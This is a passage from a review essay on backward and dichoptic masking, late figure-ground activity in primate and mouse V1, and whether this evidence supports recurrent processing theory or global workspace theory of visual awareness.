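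Their second argument is based on dichoptic masking, in which one eye sees the target and the other sees the mask. In people, this hides the target as effectively as ordinary masking. But when Macknik and Martinez-Conde recorded from the thalamus and V1 of awake monkeys, every neuron showed ordinary masking, while only some of the V1 neurons with input from both eyes showed dichoptic masking. Even there, inhibition between the eyes was weak. They argue that if feedback from higher areas caused the masking in early areas, it should have produced the dichoptic effect there too.

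This is good evidence that masking of simple targets in early areas does not need feedback. But it concerns the whole response to a target, while Lamme found a small late difference that depends on context. To test his finding in the same way, researchers would show a texture figure to one eye and the pattern mask to the other. If the figure became invisible and the modulation disappeared while direct inhibition between the eyes remained weak, the explanation based on inhibition within V1 would be hard to defend.

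Inhibition between neighbouring edges may not fully explain metacontrast either. *Border-ownership reversals determine the strength of metacontrast masking* (2026) reports that masks are less effective when they don't change which side the target's border belongs to. Such masks also differ physically from ordinary ones, so the researchers designed two masks that differ only at a few inner corners, one seen as two transparent bars and the other as four rectangles. They attribute the strength of masking to the reversal of ownership. If they are right, an inhibitory account would have to include neurons that represent how the scene is organised as well as neurons that respond to its edges.

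### A model without feedback

Hans Supèr, first author on the 2001 detection paper, later tested with August Romeo whether masking a texture figure requires feedback. They simulated two layers of spiking neurons, with connections running only from the first layer to the second. One channel responded to the feature that defined the figure and another to the feature that defined the background. Each neuron in the second layer received excitation from the matching point in the first layer and inhibition from the region around it. Because the background covered a large area, second-layer neurons responding to it were strongly inhibited and fell silent. Those responding to the small figure received much less inhibition and fired a burst.

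In the model, a pattern mask increased the inhibition on the figure neurons, whose firing fell from 240 to 117 spikes per second at short SOAs, and reduced the inhibition on the background neurons, whose firing rose to the same level. The difference between figure and background almost disappeared at the shortest SOA, while the first layer's activity hardly changed. A uniform mask left the figure signal in place, as in the monkeys. Because the model reproduces this result through surround inhibition, the uniform-mask control does not show whether pattern masks work by interrupting feedback or by changing surround inhibition.

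Supèr and Romeo concluded that masking a figure is "not specific to the interruption of feedback processing". The model supports that conclusion logically, because it has no feedback to interrupt, but it is much weaker as a description of V1. In the monkeys, the same neurons gave an equal initial burst to figure and background and distinguished them only later. In the model, the second-layer neurons distinguish them from their first burst, and the mask changes that burst. The activity that survives the mask is in a different layer. Some of the model's behaviour with the uniform mask also depends on rebound spikes, which neurons fire when released from inhibition, and Supèr and Romeo say it is unknown whether these contribute to the signal in the monkey.

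The model predicts that the mask should raise the response to the background as well as lower the response to the figure. Recordings could check this, and Supèr and Romeo noted that it still needed testing. A rise in the background response would support their mechanism but would not prove it. Poort and colleagues found that background activity in V1 normally falls late in the response, so a mask that interrupted whatever causes that fall could also raise the background response.

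### Human EEG and contextual illusions

In 2007 Fahrenfort and colleagues looked for the same pattern in people, using EEG and textures that contained a figure. The mask removed later activity related to the difference in line orientation but spared the earlier activity. *Automatic Detection of Orientation Contrast Occurs at Early but Not Earliest Stages* (2018) reported a similar result when the texture difference was irrelevant to the task and people were attending elsewhere. Masking had no detectable effect on the response to orientation contrast between 70 and 110 ms, and its first significant effect came at around 250 ms. These experiments support the 2002 finding that a mask spares early activity and disrupts later activity. They do not show that the later activity depended on feedback, and scalp recordings cannot place it in V1. The effect at 250 ms also came well after the signal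 appears in monkeys, at roughly 100 ms.

A more recent EEG experiment tested another possibility, that late activity disappears under a mask simply because people do badly at the task. Its 30 participants looked for an illusory triangle, formed by three discs with wedges cut out. In one condition, a mask made the triangle hard to see. In another, the triangle appeared soon after a first target, while attention was still occupied. The researchers adjusted the mask until performance in the two conditions matched. A classifier could still be used to identify which way the stimulus pointed, based on activity at 75 to 95 ms, and masking reduced its accuracy only slightly. But at 200 to 250 ms, information about the illusory triangle was much weaker under masking than under inattention. Information specific to the illusion, rather than to the alignment of its edges, was absent under masking.

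Masking therefore affects visual processing in a way that an equally damaging lapse of attention does not. This is better evidence that masking disrupts integration than the earlier EEG results, and it is what Lamme's account predicts. However, the role of feedback is still inferred. The researchers relied on other work linking illusory figures to feedback and aligned edges to horizontal connections, and they acknowledged that EEG cannot measure either directly.

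EEG timing is a poor guide to the cause of masking because it changes with the stimulus. In *The neural correlates of metacontrast masking are stimulus specific*, Contemori, Musa and colleagues (2026) showed people symmetrical shapes followed by a surrounding ring. Performance was worst when the ring appeared 50 ms after the shape did. Symmetry-specific activity at 276 to 424 ms followed this pattern, but activity in two time windows taken from an earlier masking study did not. Contemori and colleagues write that researchers still debate whether feedforward or feedback processing explains metacontrast.

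Nakamura and Murakami studied masking with an illusion in which a nearly vertical patch of stripes appears to tilt away from the tilted patches around it. Their mask was four dots that appeared with the target patch and either disappeared with it or stayed on for another 300 ms. The dots that stayed on weakened the illusion, but only when the surrounding patches appeared with the target or after it. They did not make people worse at judging small differences in the target's tilt. So the mask had cut short a slow influence from the surrounding patches, which is close to what Lamme proposed for texture figures. But Nakamura and Murakami suggest that horizontal connections within V1 may produce the slow part of such influences, and feedback the fast part. If so, a mask that stops a slow influence could be acting entirely within V1.

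### Recent imaging of monkey V1

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Neural correlates of perceptual similarity masking in primate V1*, studied a different kind of masking, in which the target and background appear together. Two macaques looked for a small horizontal grating, which appeared on half the trials against a larger grating whose orientation varied. They reported it with an eye movement, as in the 2001 task. The target was hardest to detect when its orientation matched the background's, as in camouflage.

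Voltage-sensitive dye imaging showed that the response to the target in V1 had two phases. At first, the extra response to the target was strongest on a matching background, the opposite of what the monkeys' performance would suggest. Later it became weakest there, in line with performance. The change came between 66 and 130 ms after onset, depending on stimulus contrast and the spatial scale of the analysis. Both phases remained when Chen and colleagues excluded trials with errors, so decision or attention signals probably did not produce them.

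They reproduced the main results with a simple model of delayed normalisation. It divides the excitation of each group of neurons by a second signal that responds to a wider range of orientations and arrives slightly later. A target and a matching background excite the same neurons at first, but once the divisor takes effect, it suppresses the response most when the two match. The model worked only if the divisor was sensitive to orientation.

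Chen and colleagues confirm that late V1 activity can track how well a monkey detects a target when early activity does not. They weaken the case for inferring feedback from late activity, since a short delay in gain control was enough to produce such a late signal. They do not refute the feedback explanation of the 2002 result, because their mask was not a backward mask and their model does not show which connections carry out the calculation it specifies, so feedback could supply part of the divisor.

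The closest recent parallel to the 2002 experiment is a study by Dennis, Edelman-Klapper and colleagues (2025), *Population responses in V1 encodes stimulus visibility in backward masking*. They trained monkeys to discriminate oriented targets followed by a pattern mask, and imaged V1 with voltage-sensitive dye. At short SOAs the monkeys were slower and less accurate. Figure-ground modulation was reduced at these SOAs, whereas Lamme's group reported that it was completely suppressed at the intervals that made the figure invisible. A different laboratory has therefore found the link between modulation and visibility with another method and task.

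Dennis and colleagues conclude that the mask interferes with the modulation, "possibly leading to diminished stimulus visibility", and call the mechanism of backward masking poorly understood. Imaging V1 alone could not identify that mechanism. Testing Lamme's explanation would require recording from V1 and V4 on the same masked trials, or blocking the feedback from V4 without a mask to see whether the modulation and the monkey's ability to detect the figure disappear together.

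## How the experiments were read as evidence about awareness

Before either monkey experiment appeared in a journal, Lamme (2000) argued in *Neural Mechanisms of Visual Awareness* that feedforward activation is not enough for awareness in any area of the brain, and that recurrent processing is necessary. The paper cites a 1999 conference abstract on V1 activity and figure-ground perception, so he already had early results to draw on. Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, were more guarded. They compared how soon different areas respond to an image, and concluded that the feedforward sweep is "probably incapable of yielding visual awareness".

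Lamme then strengthened the claim. *Why visual attention and awareness are different* (2003) separated awareness from attention, which meant that people might be aware of things they do not attend to or report. *Separate neural definitions of visual consciousness and visual attention* (2004) says that recurrent activity generates consciousness, and *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006) suggests that scientists could even define consciousness as recurrent processing. These papers set out recurrent processing theory, which holds that an observer consciously sees a stimulus when it sets off recurrent processing in visual cortex, even if the observer cannot report it.

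### The argument from the monkey data

The part of the argument that uses the monkey experiments has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Feedforward processing can occur without seeing.
2. Recurrent processing is absent when a stimulus is not seen.
3. Therefore recurrent processing is what makes vision conscious.

The first premise has good support. The early V1 burst was the same whether or not the monkey reported the figure, and masking did not abolish it. Lamme adds that masked stimuli that observers cannot detect still briefly activate neurons in the temporal lobe, the frontal eye fields and motor cortex. But feedforward processing might sometimes be enough for seeing, even if it often is not. A commentary on Lamme's work, *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), argues that people may consciously perceive the gist of a scene through feedforward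 processing alone. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* goes further and proposes that feedforward activity in layer 4 of V1 reflects visual experience, while feedback reflects cognition.

The second premise generalises from the 2001 and 2002 results. In those experiments, one product of recurrent processing, figure-ground modulation, was absent when the monkey failed to see the figure. But a monkey that misses a textured square presumably still sees the texture, and a monkey shown a mask sees the mask, so the missing signal did not accompany a loss of all visual experience. Recurrent processing theory therefore needs the further assumption that other recurrent activity, which nobody measured, let the animal see the texture.

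Even if both premises are true, the conclusion goes further than they support. A correlate of seeing varies with it, a necessary condition must be present for seeing to occur, and a sufficient condition is always accompanied by seeing. The monkey data show that the late signal is a correlate of the animal's report. They are also what one would expect if the signal were necessary for seeing a textured figure, but they do not establish this, because neither experiment changed the signal on its own. Nor can they show that the signal is sufficient, because neither experiment recorded outside V1, and activity elsewhere in the brain may have been equally important on the trials when the monkey reported a figure.

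### Recurrent processing without a report

When Supèr and colleagues increased the number of catch trials in the 2001 experiment, the monkey raised its response criterion, and the late signal then appeared on misses too. Lamme acknowledges that recurrent processing without reportable awareness seems to refute the claim that such processing is sufficient for awareness. He replies that only the response criterion had changed, so the monkey may have seen the figure without reporting it.

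That is plausible, but it weakens the main result, which depends on treating misses as evidence that the monkey had not seen the figure. If the late signal is used to decide which misses count as unseen, the experiment can no longer test whether the signal accompanies seeing. A graded signal compared with a criterion would also produce this outcome, as it did in the simulations by Fahrenfort and colleagues.

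Lamme cites a similar result in people. Participants watched a stream of letters while textured squares occasionally appeared in the background. Half of them said afterwards that they had not seen any squares, yet EEG, magnetic recordings and functional MRI all showed signs of recurrent processing in visual areas. This is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something obvious while attending to something else. Lamme argues that the participants may have seen the squares and forgotten them. Their reports cannot settle this, because someone who forgot the squares would give the same answer as someone who never saw them.

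Lamme therefore turns to arguments from neuroscience. People can report a stimulus when recurrent processing includes both visual areas and the frontal and parietal areas involved in attention and report. Masked stimuli can activate frontal neurons without being seen, so Lamme infers that awareness requires recurrent processing but not frontal involvement. But the masking evidence shows only that brief frontal activation is not enough for awareness. Sustained frontal activity, or recurrent processing that includes frontal areas, could still be necessary.

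Lamme's other main argument is that recurrent processing, unlike a feedforward sweep, keeps connected neurons active at the same time, as they must be for their connections to strengthen, and so can change the brain through learning in a way that the sweep does not. This is a reason to treat recurrent processing as a distinct kind of activity, but it doesn't show that the activity is conscious unless one already accepts that consciousness and learning go together. Lamme compares his proposed definition to calling dolphins mammals or sodium a metal, where scientists overrode appearances. But biologists could check that dolphins share many other traits with mammals, while the only independent check on consciousness is the kind of report that his definition is meant to overrule.

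Lamme (2020) is more cautious in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, writing that necessity and sufficiency are hard to establish in practice and that most experiments find correlations. He still cites both monkey experiments as evidence that figure-ground signals depend on the figure being consciously visible. He also argues that these signals disappear when a mask hides a figure but survive when a person fails to attend to it.

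This distinction creates a difficulty for the 2001 result. The figures the monkeys missed were salient and unmasked, and the group later compared such misses to absent-mindedness. If the monkeys were simply inattentive, the modulation should have survived, but it was absent. Lamme could answer that visual processing had failed on those trials, but the main evidence for that is the missing modulation.

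### The global workspace account

Late V1 activity has a smaller role in global neuronal workspace theory than in Lamme's recurrent processing theory. In the workspace theory, a stimulus becomes conscious when its signal reaches higher areas strongly enough to cause "ignition". During ignition, activity in those areas suddenly becomes self-sustaining, and recurrent connections broadcast the information across the brain, making it available for memory, decisions and report. Both theories involve recurrent processing, but they differ on whether a loop within visual cortex is enough or whether frontal and parietal cortex must take part.

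Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold for conscious report*, followed the signal from V1 to frontal cortex. The team included Roelfsema and Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of the workspace theory. On half the trials, a faint circle two degrees wide appeared for 50 ms in the receptive fields of the recorded neurons. After a further 450 ms, the monkey looked at where the circle had been, or at a separate grey dot if it had seen nothing. The monkeys reported a circle on about 5 to 10 per cent of the trials without one.

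This task avoids two problems of the 2001 experiment because the monkeys made an eye movement for "no" as well as for "yes", and the delay kept these movements out of the main period of analysis, the first 300 ms after the stimulus appeared.

The researchers compared hits and misses at the same contrast and calculated the miss fraction, which is activity on misses as a percentage of activity on hits. For difficult stimuli, which the monkeys usually missed, the miss fraction was 46 per cent in V1 and 14 per cent in V4. Much of the signal had been lost before V1 or on the way to V4. For easy stimuli, the miss fraction was still 83 per cent in V4 but only 22 per cent in frontal cortex. For stimuli of intermediate difficulty, it fell from 62 per cent in V4 to 33 per cent in frontal cortex. Weak signals tended to fade early, while stronger ones got through the visual areas and were lost later.

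Electrical stimulation of V1 gave similar results. The current made the monkeys report a phosphene, an illusory spot of light, and the miss fraction in V4 rose from 16 per cent for the weakest currents to 83 per cent for the strongest. Because the experimenters had started the signal in V1, the result confirms that a signal can leave V1 and still fail to produce a report, either because it fades before V4 or fails further on.

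In V1 and V4, easy stimuli that the monkey missed produced at least as much activity as difficult stimuli that it reported. If a monkey saw a stimulus whenever activity in these areas passed a fixed level, it should have reported those easy stimuli too. The amount of activity in V1 and V4 therefore does not determine the report. In frontal cortex, activity was stronger for reported stimuli than for missed ones at every contrast, and the two were much more sharply separated than in V1 and V4.

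This is strong evidence against a simple threshold in V1, but Lamme never proposed one. His claim is about recurrent processing, and total activity in a contrast task includes both recurrent processing and the feedforward response. A circle with higher contrast produces a stronger response in V1 from the start. A missed high-contrast circle could therefore produce the same total activity as a detected low-contrast one, even if the missed circle triggered less recurrent processing. In the texture task, figure-ground modulation isolates the effect of context, but van Vugt and colleagues did not measure any such contextual signal.

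Their results for later activity are more relevant. From 300 to 500 ms, V1 and V4 were more active on hits than on misses. In the team's computer model, this happens because ignition in frontal and parietal areas sends feedback to visual cortex. Late V1 activity would then be a consequence of conscious access, not its source. But the difference between hits and misses in the 2001 experiment began at about 100 ms, which leaves little time for ignition and a return signal. Van Ham and colleagues also found figure-ground modulation when the figure was irrelevant to the monkey's task. The workspace model therefore explains V1 activity several hundred milliseconds after a stimulus better than it explains the start of Lamme's signal.

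### Frontal activity, report and perceptual suppression

Lamme's best reply to the frontal recordings is that they may reflect reporting a stimulus rather than seeing it. Van Vugt and colleagues recorded from frontal neurons that help to plan eye movements, and to answer "yes", the monkey had to look towards those neurons' receptive fields. The researchers acknowledge that their design does not separate the areas needed for experience from those needed for report, and that the role of these neurons in reporting, an explanation Lamme and others had put forward in 2015, may be enough to explain their frontal results.

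Preparing a report may explain much of the frontal activity in the experiment by Van Vugt and colleagues, but they cite evidence from binocular flash suppression that it cannot explain all frontal activity linked to seeing. In this procedure, one eye views an image, and the experimenter then flashes a different image to the other eye. The viewer sees the new image and stops seeing the old one, although it is still in front of the first eye. In the recordings they cite, frontal neurons followed the image the monkey perceived, even though the monkey did not have to report anything.

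Flash suppression is also a problem for Lamme, because most V1 neurons continue to respond to the image that has disappeared from view. In one study, only about 20 per cent of V1 neurons changed their activity with the percept. Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014) note in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex* that any such changes in earlier work were much smaller than those produced by switching the physical image. They recorded from V1 in awake and anaesthetised macaques and found a small but significant effect in both. At least some of the effect therefore arises without consciousness, unlike figure-ground modulation, which disappeared under anaesthesia in the 1998 experiment.

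The close match between V1 activity and report in Lamme's experiments thus does not extend to every way of making a stimulus invisible. His theory can accommodate this, since it requires recurrent processing in visual cortex but does not require all V1 neurons to fire less when an image is suppressed. According to the 2010 commentary, however, studies of perceptual suppression show recurrent processing in visual cortex for objects the observer cannot see. This claim is more damaging because, if it is correct, recurrent processing is not sufficient for seeing, unless Lamme can specify which kind of recurrence counts.

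Lamme regarded the evidence from binocular rivalry, a related procedure in which perception alternates between two images, as unclear. He noted that functional MRI had found a strong correlation between V1 activity and perception in people, but that V1 neurons in monkeys responded to the suppressed image. The monkey recordings measured how often neurons fired. As van Vugt and colleagues point out, functional MRI also picks up activity at the synapses where feedback arrives, even when that activity does not change the firing rate.

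### Late V1 activity in mice

In *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex*, Ciceri, Oude Lohuis and colleagues (2024) used mouse recordings from two tasks to investigate where late V1 activity comes from. In one task, mice licked a spout when a moving grating changed orientation. In the other, they turned a wheel to bring the higher-contrast of two patterns to the centre of the screen. V1 responded in two waves. The early wave, which lasted until about 200 ms in the first task, was the same on hits and misses, but the late wave was stronger on hits.

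In the second task, false alarms and wrong choices raised activity in frontal and parietal cortex but produced no clear late wave in V1. The wave is therefore not just a by-product of movement, and the result also suggests that activity in those higher areas is not enough to produce it.

The recordings did not show which route the signal took to V1, so the researchers built a model with three areas: V1, posterior parietal cortex and prefrontal cortex. They took the connection strengths between areas from anatomical data and tuned the other settings by hand until the model reproduced the recorded activity. The parietal connection to V1 was almost nine times as strong as the direct prefrontal one, and weakening it even slightly abolished the late wave. When the researchers removed the prefrontal connection to V1 from the start, a stronger stimulus could restore the wave. But isolating prefrontal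 cortex altogether prevented the wave, because prefrontal input to parietal cortex was needed to build up activity there.

If monkey V1 works in the same way, a loop between V1 and neighbouring visual areas cannot produce late activity of this kind without frontal cortex, which would favour the workspace theory. An earlier experiment in mice, which Ciceri and colleagues cite, found that late activity depended on a secondary motor area. This supports the frontal part of the route, but the parietal part still needs an experimental test.

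The result is harder to apply to Lamme's signal. The late wave in mice came roughly 100 ms after the figure-ground signal would have started in a monkey, and neither mouse task required the animal to separate a textured figure from its background. The model's "parietal" area also corresponds to two secondary visual areas in the mouse. So the route's last step, from these areas back to V1, is close to the feedback Lamme had in mind, although in the model it depends on frontal input.

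### Disrupting human V1 with magnetic pulses

Recordings alone cannot show whether late V1 activity contributes to vision or is a by-product of processing elsewhere. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) can help, because its magnetic pulses briefly disrupt the cortex under the skull. The review *Behavior in Oblivion* credits Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001) with the first empirical evidence that awareness needs recurrent processing. They applied timed pulses and concluded that signals from extrastriate cortex must return to V1 for a person to be aware of them.

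Wokke, Sligte and colleagues applied the method to figures much like Lamme's in *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation* (2012). The team, which included Lamme, showed people a field of random dots, some of which moved for 33 ms. In a "frame" stimulus, a square ring of dots moved differently from everything else. In a "stack", the area inside the ring also moved in its own direction, so it looked like a smaller square lying on a larger one. A third stimulus had no figure. Frames and stacks had the same borders, so the visual system had to work out which surfaces belonged together to tell them apart.

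The researchers gave a pair of pulses over V1 and V2 at one of three times and analysed the results of 11 people. Pulses at 96 to 119 ms made people worse at identifying both frames and stacks. Pulses at 156 to 179 ms affected neither. Pulses at 236 to 259 ms made people worse only at identifying stacks, which they more often mistook for frames. Sham stimulation, with the coil tilted away from the head, had no such effect on accuracy.

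The late pulses provide evidence that late activity in early visual cortex is needed for a perceptual task, which the monkey recordings could not show. People mistook more stacks for frames, but probably not because of a bias towards answering "frame", which should also have made them better at identifying frames. Wokke and colleagues report no such improvement. They suggest that the unaffected period in the middle fits feedback better than slow horizontal connections, but say that firm conclusions would require stimulating higher areas too.

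However, the experiment tested whether people could tell the stimuli apart, not whether they saw them. The pulses did not, at any of the three times, make people more likely to mistake a frame or a stack for the stimulus with no figure. The late activity was necessary for judging the surfaces correctly, but disrupting it did not make the figure invisible. An experiment in which people reported whether they saw anything at all would be more useful for Lamme's purposes.

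*Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* measured detection. Early pulses had the greatest effect both on conscious detection and on correct responses to stimuli people said they had not seen. Later pulses appeared to affect measures related to the response criterion. The paper concludes that early processing is more perceptual and that later recurrent processing has more to do with how people respond, which is nearly the reverse of Lamme's view. The finding about the criterion came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. It also fits poorly with Wokke's results, since a general change in willingness to report a figure would not make people confuse stacks with frames.
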